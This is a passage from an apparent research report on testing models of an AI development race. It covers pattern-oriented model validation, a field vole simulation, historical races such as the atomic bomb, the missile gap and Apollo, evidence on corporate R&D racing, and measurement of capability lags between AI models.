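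| | Smaller prize | Baseline | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize share π | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contest sensitivity κ, per month | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Research share when all three race | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rivals' share if one laboratory cuts its own to 25% | 51% | 49% | 47% |
| Rivals' share if one laboratory cuts its own to 0.06% | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| Probability of catastrophe in that last case | 58% | 57% | 54% |

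The opposite responses occur only when restraint is moderate. With the smaller prize, the rivals speed up if the restrained laboratory finishes less than about seven months after them. If that laboratory nearly stops, the rivals slow down in all three versions.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A laboratory that hopes its own moderate restraint will persuade others to slow down needs to know which pair is closer to the truth. A regulator can choose between restraint by one laboratory and a common rule without knowing this, at least if the rest of the model is right. In all three versions, the probability of catastrophe stays above 50 percent when one laboratory nearly stops and is 6 percent under the common rule.

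Theory can rule out some pairs without new data. A π of 0.25 with a κ of 0.15 also satisfies the racing condition, but it does not give an equilibrium. The prize is so small compared with the business each laboratory would keep anyway that one laboratory could raise its payoff by about 4 percent by cutting its research share to 0.33 percent. However, both pairs in the table do give an equilibrium.

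To tell those two versions apart, we would need to see how rivals change their research shares when one laboratory holds back for its own reasons. The pauses at some laboratories in 2026 offer a first opportunity. But if one laboratory halves its research share, its rivals' responses differ by only about four percentage points between the two versions, and outsiders have only rough figures for how laboratories use their compute. Rivals might also change course because of a new model or new funding.

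Another way would be to measure κ directly, by studying how much a head start helps a company become the market leader. A year's head start multiplies the odds by about 3.1 in the version with the smaller prize and by about 1.8 in the one with the larger prize. Once κ was known, π could be calculated from the product. But a year's lead in today's market may help much less, or much more, than a year's lead during takeoff.

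Even if we knew both parameters, the racing condition could be wrong. With the baseline prize and the fitted κ, the research share rises from 11 percent with two laboratories to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race faster, but for a different reason. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed.

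The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues and the model by Gan both predict that laboratories speed up when a new competitor enters, so observing a speed-up would not help us choose between them. Records of safety spending would be more useful, because more competition reduces the share of resources that goes to safety in the first model, whereas Gan holds that share fixed.

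## Testing a model against several patterns at once

Two versions of Gan's model fit the same research share equally well, but even a rough estimate of a second quantity could distinguish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's head start multiplied a laboratory's odds of winning by between 1.5 and 2.5. That would rule out the version with the smaller prize, which gives a factor of 3.1, and keep the version with the larger prize, which gives 1.8.

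Ecologists have developed this idea into a method called pattern-oriented modelling. When modellers use it for validation, they keep only the versions of a model that reproduce several different observed patterns at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, *Science*, 2005) presented it as a general strategy for simulating systems of many interacting agents, such as ecosystems, financial markets and cities. Troost and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard in ecological modelling.

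### How the method works

The modeller first chooses patterns at different scales. For an animal population, one pattern might be how far individuals move, and another how total numbers change over decades. For a race model, the scales could range from a single release to the ranking of the leading laboratories over several years.

Each pattern then needs a criterion for deciding whether the model reproduces it. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012) advises starting with simple criteria, such as whether a trend looks right or whether the model's average falls within the confidence limits of the data.

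Next, the modeller compares rival mechanisms by putting each into the full model in turn and rejecting any that cannot reproduce the patterns. For example, a modeller could take Gan's explanation of why laboratories speed up when a new competitor enters, test it in a race model, and then test the explanation by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues in the same model.

The last step deals with parameters that nobody has measured well. The modeller draws many sets of values for them, runs the model with each set, and discards any set that fails to reproduce even one of the patterns. The modeller then uses all the remaining sets, not just the best-fitting one, to answer the model's original question.

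### Why weak patterns add up

Populations of some small mammals rise and fall in cycles of several years. More than one mechanism can produce this striking pattern, so the pattern alone is usually not enough to identify its cause. Topping and colleagues suggest also using less striking facts, such as how the cycles vary with latitude and the type of predator, or how the animals behave when numbers are high or low. An explanation that accounts for the cycles may fail to explain one of these facts.

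Suppose one strong pattern rules out 90 percent of the candidate versions of a model, while each of four weak patterns rules out only half. If passing some of the weak patterns doesn't change a version's chance of passing the others, only one version in 16, or about 6 percent, passes all four, compared with the 10 percent that pass the strong pattern. But if the four weak patterns were the same fact measured in four ways, half of the versions would be left.

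### The field vole study

Topping and colleagues applied the method to an existing field vole simulation that researchers use to study the effects of pesticides and land-use changes. The program follows each vole on a detailed map as it looks for a territory, breeds and dies. The team adjusted 17 parameters to match four groups of patterns.

| Patterns | Source of the data | Main pass mark | Final result |
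|---|---|---|---|
| Sex ratio, density of females and ages | An island in Finland, 1968 | Sex ratios and density within 2%; ages as close as possible | Density 0.4% too high; sex ratios off by 2.1% in spring and 1.3% in summer |
| Density by habitat and season | 22 observations, mostly from published studies | Average error below 0.5 on a natural log scale, a factor of about 1.6 | Average error of 0.4, a factor of about 1.5 |
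| Movement | Traps in a Swedish meadow | For males' longest movements, an average within 19 m of the observed 28.6 m | 41.9 m |
| Changes in numbers over decades | Literature on population cycles | Both regular cycles and irregular fluctuations, depending on landscape and predators | Both appeared |

In their first attempt, Topping and colleagues tried to match the Finnish data by simulating a block of good habitat inside an equally large area that voles could cross but not live in. The fit was very good, but the same parameter values gave completely unacceptable densities for the second group of patterns, mainly because the risk of dying while moving between territories was wrong. Testing only the first group would not have revealed this error.

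They then mapped the real island, using Google Earth images and descriptions of tourist routes, and fitted the parameters again. They also changed the model, for example by adding a risk of death each time a vole moved away and by letting a male evict a younger one only if the age difference was at least 30 days. The whole process took about 48,000 runs. The final version did reasonably well on all four groups, but it matched the ages of the Finnish voles less closely than a version fitted to those data alone, with an error for males of 0.298 compared with 0.088.

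Topping and colleagues had let territory sizes and the age at first breeding vary freely. The best-fitting values were close to those field researchers had reported, which provided a further check on the model.

A single run took between 30 minutes and 12 hours, so the team searched largely by hand and could not find every parameter set that would pass. Any sets they missed might give different predictions. The patterns could not test every mechanism either. Male voles sometimes kill the young of other males, but including this in the model made no difference to the fit. Topping and colleagues kept it because it happens in nature and could matter in other situations, such as when voles are scarce. Similarly, a mechanism that operates only near the end of an AI race, such as a government takeover of the laboratories, might not affect any pattern we can observe now.

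The improved model often put twice as many voles in the best habitats as the old one had, but the results of several pesticide assessments hardly changed.

### A thousand versions of a race model

Suppose a modeller draws 1,000 parameter sets for a race model and checks each against three patterns in the competition. The first is that laboratories test less when a rival catches up, and 400 sets reproduce it. Of the same 1,000 sets, 300 reproduce the second pattern and 250 reproduce the third. If reproducing some of the patterns makes a set no more or less likely to reproduce the others, the expected number that reproduce all three is 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 30.

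Now suppose the second pattern is that no laboratory stays ahead for more than two years, and the third is that none stays ahead for more than one year. Every set that passes the third must also pass the second, so the second excludes no additional sets. If the first pattern is still independent of the others, about 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 100 sets survive. The modeller could truthfully report three passes in either case, but the tests exclude fewer sets when the patterns overlap.

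The number of survivors also depends on the values the modeller chose to try. If the modeller doubled the range of one parameter and all the added values failed, about 15 of 1,000 sets would survive instead of 30, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI laboratories.

A regulator needs to know whether the surviving parameter sets all lead to the same decision. In the earlier example, the regulator should require six more months of testing only if q, the probability that a careless rival overtakes, is below one third. Suppose that each parameter set gives a value of q, and that q is below one third in 600 of the original 1,000 sets. If q is also below one third in 18 of the 30 surviving sets, the share is still 60 percent, so the regulator is as uncertain as before even though the tests excluded 97 percent of the sets. If 100 sets survive instead and q is below one third in all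 of them, the decision is clear, at least within this model.

Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, pass on a reviewer's suggestion that, for policy questions, validation should count as successful if the observations narrow down the possible models until all the remaining ones give the same answer. The modeller then does not need to find the single correct version.

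The surviving parameter sets may still agree only because all 1,000 sets share a wrong assumption, which varying the parameters cannot reveal. If the rule is the better choice in 18 of 30 surviving sets, it has a 60 percent chance of being the better choice only if the modeller drew parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are.

The hazard is especially hard to narrow down this way. If the modeller draws it independently of the other parameters and none of the three patterns depends on it, the surviving sets will have about the same spread of hazards as the original 1,000.

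### A model built to reproduce the history of computing

Economists have a related approach, the history-friendly model, which aims to reproduce the history of a particular industry, including the order of events. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues published the first one, a simulation of the computer industry, in 1999 and described it in *History-Friendly models* (2001).

Firms in the simulation begin with transistors and random budgets, and they can sell a computer once it is good enough for some group of customers. Large companies buy mainframes and care most about performance, while small users want cheap personal computers (PCs). Customers are more likely to choose a computer if it is better, or if its maker advertises more or already has a large market share. The effect of market share represents brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching. Later, microprocessors become available and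 new firms use them to start the PC market.

The simulation reproduces the main events. One firm, representing IBM, soon dominates the mainframe market and stays dominant after microprocessors arrive. It then enters the PC market and wins a significant share, but does not dominate it.

One objection is that Malerba and colleagues built the model to do this. They based its parameters on economists' existing explanations for IBM's success, so in the model market share matters a great deal to mainframe buyers and much less to PC buyers. They also copied IBM's strategy of setting up a separate PC division. Windrum and colleagues note that history-friendly modellers use historical knowledge both to build and calibrate a model and to validate its output. The computer industry has only one history, so matching it is not an independent test if the modellers used the same events to choose their assumptions.

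The original paper, *'History-friendly' models of industry evolution* (1999), makes a more modest claim. Malerba and colleagues had turned a verbal theory into a formal model and found that it was consistent and could generate the facts it was meant to explain. This is still useful, because a verbal explanation can sound convincing without producing the expected result. They also ran the model with a different history, in which microprocessors arrived before any firm dominated mainframes, and the firm representing IBM failed to win a significant share of the PC market. Timing therefore matters in the model, though nobody can rerun the real history to check.

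In the simulation, if a regulator splits the dominant mainframe firm ten years after it reaches 75 percent of the market, one of the halves takes the lead and the market becomes concentrated again. If the split comes after 20 years, the technology has little room left to improve, and the market stays divided between the two halves.

Malerba and colleagues then removed the effect of market share on customers from the model. A dominant firm still tended to emerge, but the market no longer became concentrated again after a break-up. Both versions of the model might pass a test of whether one firm came to dominate mainframes, even though they give different predictions about how well a break-up works. Evidence on how readily mainframe customers switched suppliers would better distinguish them.

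### Where the method can mislead

A modeller who already knows what a model produces can choose patterns that it will reproduce. Suppose there are ten possible patterns and a wrong model has an independent 30 percent chance of reproducing each. It has only a 2.7 percent chance of reproducing three patterns named in advance, but a 62 percent chance of reproducing at least three of the ten, and the modeller could report only those. Naming the patterns before running the model helps, but modellers of the AI race already know much of what has happened in it. They could let a supporter of a rival model choose the patterns, and should report every pattern they tried.

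Pass marks can also be too loose. In the vole study, the males' longest movements were almost 50 percent longer in the simulation than in the field, but the result still passed because any average between about 10 and 48 metres was acceptable. Topping and colleagues say that their pass mark for densities was arbitrary, and they accepted the spring sex ratio although it narrowly missed its limit. They required less precision for each successive group of patterns, partly to save time and to avoid over-fitting (matching the peculiarities of particular data).

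Stricter pass marks would not necessarily have been better. Topping and colleagues required a close match to the density of females on one Finnish island in one year, so their model predicted too many voles in unmanaged grassland elsewhere. A pass mark should be only as precise as the data allow. Modellers can also recount the survivors under stricter and looser marks. If the survivors lead to the same policy advice each time, the exact mark does not matter for that decision.

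Broad patterns can be too easy to reproduce, even when the match is judged strictly. Malerba and colleagues worried about this in earlier economic simulations, because very different models seemed to produce the same general facts. They hoped a detailed sequence of events would be harder to reproduce. It is harder, but only if the modeller has not built that sequence into the assumptions.

Some built-in patterns are easy to spot. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, so a stable safety share would exclude none of the 1,000 parameter sets. The problem is harder to notice when each pattern has its own parameter. In a race model, one parameter might affect only how long leads last, another only how much laboratories test, and a third only how much they spend. The three patterns would then be independent, and 30 sets could survive, as in the earlier example. But the three matches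 would be calibrations, because the modeller could have matched almost any other observations by adjusting each parameter separately.

Topping and colleagues argue that patterns should not be completely independent. The sex ratio and the age structure of a vole population both depend on which animals die and when, so a modeller cannot adjust one without affecting the other. The public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice* has a similar link, because a modeller must use a single value of enmity to explain how much laboratories test at every size of lead.

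## What past technology races can and cannot supply

Finished races can supply patterns for testing a race model. We know how the races to the atomic bomb and the Moon ended, and economists have data on products and research programmes from several commercial races. A modeller could check, for instance, whether a model predicts when competitors that fall behind speed up and when they give up. But AI laboratories may not behave as governments did in 1945 or as makers of disk drives did in the 1980s, so the modeller also needs a reason to expect the same pattern in AI.

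### Racing against a rival who was not there

In the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that can see its rivals are far behind takes more care. The Manhattan Project shows what one real leader did in that position.

The Manhattan Project's scientists and leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to find out how far they had got. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that documents from Strasbourg settled the question in November 1944. According to his account, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal,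 September 1944*, Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

The Americans carried on. They tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945, eight months after the discovery and two months after Germany surrendered.

A model in which rivalry is the only reason to hurry would predict a slowdown once the rival is gone. In Gan's model, for example, a laboratory with no rivals has only its discount rate as a reason to finish early. The Manhattan Project had other reasons. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already built most of the plants for making the bomb's material. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union, which would make the continued effort a race against a different rival. We can't tell from one case how much each reason mattered.

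In the missile gap, the United States responded to a Soviet lead that did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American agencies then forecast how many ICBMs it would deploy. A May 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists their 1960 forecasts. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the joint estimate of September 1961 and the Air Force's dissent.

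| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The joint estimate of June 1961 had still been 50 to 100 launchers. A CIA history (1975) describes the central issue in the dispute as "an information gap of major proportions", which photographs, intercepted communications and secret sources closed in late 1961. This evidence also made the forecast for 1963 much better. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number of operational launchers on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120.

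John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. To reproduce this response, a race model has to let competitors react to the lead they believe a rival has. A modeller who used the actual missile counts might conclude that the United States was not responding to its rival at all.

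But a mistaken belief cannot explain the whole build-up, which continued after September 1961. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The September estimate still expected the Soviet force to grow, so the Americans may have been responding to a future threat. Domestic interests may have mattered too. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet force each time.

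### How long followers took, and when spending fell

The early nuclear tests provide diffusion lags. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the United States. For thermonuclear weapons, which also use fusion, the lag depends on which Soviet test counts. The United States exploded a two-stage device on 1 November 1952. On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, but its single-stage design could not be scaled up nearly as far. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955.

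The thermonuclear lag was either 9 or 37 months, depending on what counts as the same capability. The first figure is four fifths shorter than the lag for the fission bomb, and the second is only about a quarter shorter. A modeller has to choose a definition before comparing these figures with a model's output, and the same problem arises when measuring leads between AI laboratories.

The lag for the fission bomb also depended on espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The Soviet test came almost four years before mid-1953, which American intelligence had considered the most likely date. Other countries took much longer, with Britain testing its first bomb 7 years after the United States, France more than 14 years after and China 19 years after. These countries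 started at different times and with different resources, so a single typical lag would mean little.

Apollo, the American programme to land people on the Moon, provides one example of how effort is timed during a technology race. The economist Iain Cockburn, in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), compares research races to an Olympic 1,500 metres final in which both runners take it easy until almost the last lap and then sprint. NASA's spending instead peaked at about $5.9 billion in 1966 and had fallen to about $4.3 billion by 1969, the year of the first landing. Its share of federal spending fell from about 4.4 to 2.3 percent over the same period.

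The fall in NASA's spending does not mean that it stopped racing. NASA had to build launch sites and develop the Saturn V rocket before it could fly to the Moon, so much of the cost came early. The Vietnam War also competed for money. NASA could not be sure of its lead either, because the Soviet Union did not acknowledge its own programme for landing people on the Moon until 1989. A race model should reproduce the fall in spending only if it separates spending from progress. If effort in the model means the current speed of work, as it does in many race models, NASA's budget is the wrong measure to compare it with.

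### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed the best-known equations for how rival states respond to each other's military spending:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' spending. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own spending restrains each side. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that do not depend on spending. If kl is greater than ab, reactions are stronger than restraint and an arms race can grow without limit. If kl is smaller, spending settles down.

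Richardson tested the equations on the 1909 to 1913 defence budgets of France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed both sides had the same coefficients, so that he could add the two equations. The yearly change in total spending should then be (k − a) times the total, plus a constant. The total rose from £199 million to £289 million, and a straight line with a slope of 0.73 came within about £2 million of every yearly change.

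The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four yearly changes. It also doesn't show that the alliances were reacting to each other. The slope gives only k − a, so k = 1 and a = 0.27 would fit as well as k = 2 and a = 1.27. The same line would even fit two alliances that ignored each other, with k = 0 and a = −0.73. In that case each side's spending would feed its own growth, perhaps because military suppliers gained political influence. Richardson's data did not rule this out; he assumed that a was positive.

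Researchers later fitted the equations to longer records, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, Greece and Turkey, and India and Pakistan. The data for India and Pakistan often supported the equations to some extent, but for other pairs the estimated reactions often were weak, had the wrong sign or changed with the period studied.

There are good reasons to expect this. Budgets change slowly, so last year's spending predicts this year's well whether or not a country is reacting to a rival. Two countries may also raise spending together because both economies are growing or both fear a third country. Governments respond to a rival's weapons and intentions as well as its spending, often using poor information, as in the missile gap. Even if the equations describe a reaction correctly, k may change when a new government takes office or a new weapon appears.

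An AI race model that makes one laboratory's spending depend on a rival's would face the same problems. If several laboratories buy more chips in the same year, they could be reacting to one another, or they could all be responding to cheaper chips or to evidence that larger models work better.

### Do companies speed up when they fall behind?

Companies compete to develop new products far more often than states race for new weapons, so economists can look for reactions to rivals across many decisions. Their theories make conflicting predictions about these reactions. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski 2003) explains that in the simplest models, a company's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so being behind makes no difference. In models with several stages, the follower usually invests less than the leader and falls further behind. In the strictest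 of these, the follower drops out as soon as the leader is even slightly ahead.

However, Doraszelski cites two studies of computer hardware as evidence that followers try to catch up. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, examined makers of hard disk drives and found that companies behind the leader innovated more, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance, and companies entering or leaving the industry. The effect was weaker when companies made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants, conditions in which rivals may matter less to each other. Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*, studied the introduction of new mainframe computers.

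However, as *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) notes, both papers are about new products. They do not show directly that one company raised its research spending because another had done so. A trailing company may have more reason to launch a new drive than the leader, whose new drive would take sales from its existing one. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) set out to separate this effect from an established company's incentive to innovate early to keep rivals out, and from any difference between its costs and an entrant's, using data on disk drives from 1981 to 1998.

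The pattern also depends on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997 and found that leaders tended to keep their lead in mature product generations. The same industry can therefore support a prediction that leaders lose their lead or that they keep it.

Even frequent changes of leader would not show that followers try harder. The economist Richard Gilbert gives the example of a leader and eight rivals who are all equally good at research. If the leader invests twice as much as each rival, it makes 2 of every 10 units of investment and so has only a 20 percent chance of making the next innovation. It will usually lose the lead even though no rival invests as much.

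A more direct test needs data on investment. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used confidential figures from ten pharmaceutical companies, covering more than 17 years, to compare spending on narrowly defined research programmes, such as those for a particular class of heart drug. Cockburn later said that the companies, five American and five European, carried out about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

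If drug companies race, each should spend more when its rivals do. But their spending might also rise together because a scientific discovery has made research in an area more promising. One of Cockburn and Henderson's best methods for separating these explanations used the 100 most cited life science papers each year, treating each paper as a sign of a new opportunity that could start research at several companies at once.

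Once they allowed for such opportunities, they found almost no relation between rivals' levels of spending, or between changes in those levels. By far the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before.

They also tested whether one company's success left fewer discoveries for the others, as it should if there is only one prize. They measured productivity as important patents per dollar of research, counting a patent as important only if the company had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive, which suggests that rivals learned from one another's work.

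These results are strong evidence against a model in which drug companies match each other's spending and only the first discovery pays, but weaker evidence against strategic behaviour in general. If companies that are far behind give up while closely matched companies speed up together, the two responses could cancel out in the average. Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that game theory can explain a wide variety of spending patterns. They studied the discovery of promising drugs, not the later clinical trials, where companies may compete differently.

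Doraszelski built a model that does allow the follower to catch up. A company's chance of success at any moment depends on its current effort u and its accumulated knowledge z:

chance of success per unit of time = λu + γz^ψ

The parameter λ measures the value of current effort, γ measures the value of past research, and ψ determines whether additional knowledge becomes more or less useful as it builds up. If γ is zero, the model reduces to one of the simplest, in which being behind makes no difference. If γ is positive, the leader can rely more on what it already knows, so it tends to reduce its effort, and the follower eventually works harder.

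This explains how catch-up could happen, but Doraszelski designed the model with the evidence of catch-up in mind, so reproducing catch-up is not an independent test of the model. One of his examples is also ambiguous. He describes Celera as the underdog in the race to sequence the human genome, which makes the public Human Genome Project the leader. But the leader was the one that visibly sped up, moving its target from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race in 1998.

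### Which patterns might carry over to AI

A pattern from a past race is a good guide to AI only if the features that produced it are similar. Visibility matters because competitors can respond only to what they see or believe. Revenue along the way lets a follower stay in the race, and easy copying helps it catch up. The number of competitors can change how fast each one goes, as it does in Gan's model. A shared risk of accidents gives even the leading company a reason to slow down.

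The table compares past races with frontier AI development, where several companies sell their products while working on better ones. Outsiders can test released models but see little of what happens inside the laboratories. Companies learn a good deal from one another, and a serious accident could harm all of them. The scores are judgments on a scale of 0 (very different from AI) to 1 (partly similar) to 2 (much like AI).

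| Past race | Number of racers | Visibility of progress | Shared accident risk | Revenue along the way | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, against Germany | 0: one real programme | 0: secret | 1: scientists considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere | 0: none | 0: little chance to copy |
| Soviet nuclear tests | 0: two states | 1: secret work, detectable tests | 1: fallout and accidental war | 0: none | 1: helped by spies |
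| Missile gap | 0: two states | 0: very poor until 1961 | 1: accidental war | 0: none | 0: slow to build and deploy |
| Apollo | 0: two states | 1: American work mostly public, Soviet work secret | 0: mainly to the crews | 0: none | 0: little copying |
| Drug discovery | 1: many companies | 2: public patents, private budgets | 0: mainly to patients and the company | 2: from other drugs | 2: companies learn from rivals |
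| Disk drives | 1: many companies, frequent entry | 2: buyers can test products | 0: very little | 2: from current drives | 2: followers can study products |
| High-end computers | 2: several companies | 2: buyers can test products | 0: very little | 2: from current machines | 1: possible but expensive |

The features that matter depend on the pattern being tested, so adding up each row would be misleading. Disk drives are a better guide than the atomic bomb for testing how quickly followers release competing products. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether Lerner's finding might apply to AI. It notes that the maker of the densest drive could take a significant share of the market from its competitors. A follower in AI may have less reason to catch up if the best model does not win customers in the same way, or if customers find it harder to switch.

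The commercial races cannot show whether competitors give up safety to go faster when a mistake could ruin all of them. The military races come closer, but they had few competitors, no customers and very different aims. The nearest parallel to the hazard in *Racing to the Precipice* is the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that this would not happen, so the project never had to choose between accepting a substantial risk of it and losing time. Nothing in the table can therefore test how a race model represents competitors' response to a large shared hazard.

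If governments took over AI development, past races between states would become better guides in some respects, because progress would probably be less visible and revenue might matter less. Patterns from those races that are irrelevant to today's companies could then become useful, though they would still come from only a few cases.

### Races that did not become famous

Famous races are a biased sample. People remember the race to the Moon because two countries tried to get there and one succeeded. They are less likely to remember a technology that two countries considered and neither pursued.

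Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments learn on 100 occasions that a rival may be ahead in some technology. They speed up on 30 occasions and do nothing on the other 70. If historians write about 27 of the 30 occasions when governments sped up but only 7 of the other 70, governments speed up in 27 of the 34 recorded cases, or 79 percent. A modeller who tested race models against that figure would reject one that correctly predicted 30 percent.

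One reply is to add races that people abandoned or only imagined, some of which are well documented. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviet Union was flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The United States had been working on such an aircraft since 1946, but Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion, and asked in the same month for money to speed up missile development. A perceived Soviet lead was therefore not enough to keep a programme going when the technology looked impractical.

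In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde had already flown. The programme was expensive, and opponents objected to the aircraft's noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Models in which followers always speed up would wrongly predict that the United States accelerated its programme.

Adding such cases reduces the bias but may not remove it. If a search finds 28 more of the quiet cases in the invented example, the share in which governments speed up falls from 79 to 44 percent, which is still too high. Programmes that officials rejected early leave fewer records. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a possible race, and a very loose definition could fill the sample with technologies that nobody seriously wanted.

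It helps to select past races by a fixed rule. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) searched patent records for races instead of relying on well-known stories. The patent office keeps new applications secret for a while, so two companies can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other's application (IPWatchdog, *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, 2020). Thompson and Kuhn found that such races were common, especially in information technology. By comparing winners with losers, they also found that winning caused companies to do more follow-on innovation, much of it close to the original patent.

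The sample avoids the bias towards famous inventions, but it includes only companies that applied, so it misses any that saw a rival ahead and gave up before applying. It can help to test what happens after a close finish, but it cannot show how often followers drop out.

The historical record also cannot include a race that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weaker evidence that races are safe than it may seem. Records of near misses are less affected by this problem because people survive to report them, although governments and companies may keep them secret for decades.

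## Measuring how long a lead lasts and how fast capability spreads

AI laboratories release new models every few weeks, so we have much more data on their leads than on those of nuclear powers or rival space programmes. Lead persistence is how long a leader stays ahead. Diffusion lag is how long a follower takes to reach a capability after the first developer does. To measure either, we need a rule for deciding when two competitors are level, as we did for the thermonuclear bomb.

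### One score for each model

Laboratories report results on different benchmarks, and the best models score close to 100 percent on the older ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula, borrowed from educational testing, for the score a model should get on each:

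expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the benchmark results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

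The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50 percent on both. A model with an ECI 8 points higher should score 65 percent on WeirdML and 84 percent on ARC-AGI.

### Points and months

The gap between a follower and the frontier can be measured vertically, as the difference in points on a given day, or horizontally, as the number of months since the world's best model was only as good as the follower's model is now.

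Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier in both points and months. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average 8 points (with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11) and four months behind. These figures look inconsistent, because a frontier rising by 15 points a year would take 6.4 months to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. A model can pass even if its main score is clearly lower. When the main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months, close to 6.4.

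The frontier also moves in steps. On 30 April 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 151.6 points, and the best model overall, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4. At 15 points a year, the gap equals 6.2 months. But the best score had stayed at about 150 until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Counting from that date, Kimi K2.6 was 5.4 months behind. If we treat Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag starts on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead, and falls to 4.6 months.

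The vertical reading depends on how the index spaces its scores. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Stretching the upper part of the scale would widen the gap in points but would not change the order of the models, so a lag based only on which score is higher would stay the same.

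The horizontal reading, the lag in months, depends on how fast the frontier is rising. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An 8-point gap is about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders have sped up, even if the followers are no closer in points.

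### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. For open-weight models, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The contrast is surprising because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference arises because the open-weight group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama. The Chinese comparison also uses a different rule, treating models as level if their scores are within one point instead of applying the 5 percent test. A modeller who sets the diffusion lag at three months instead of seven may therefore be unknowingly choosing one rule over the other.

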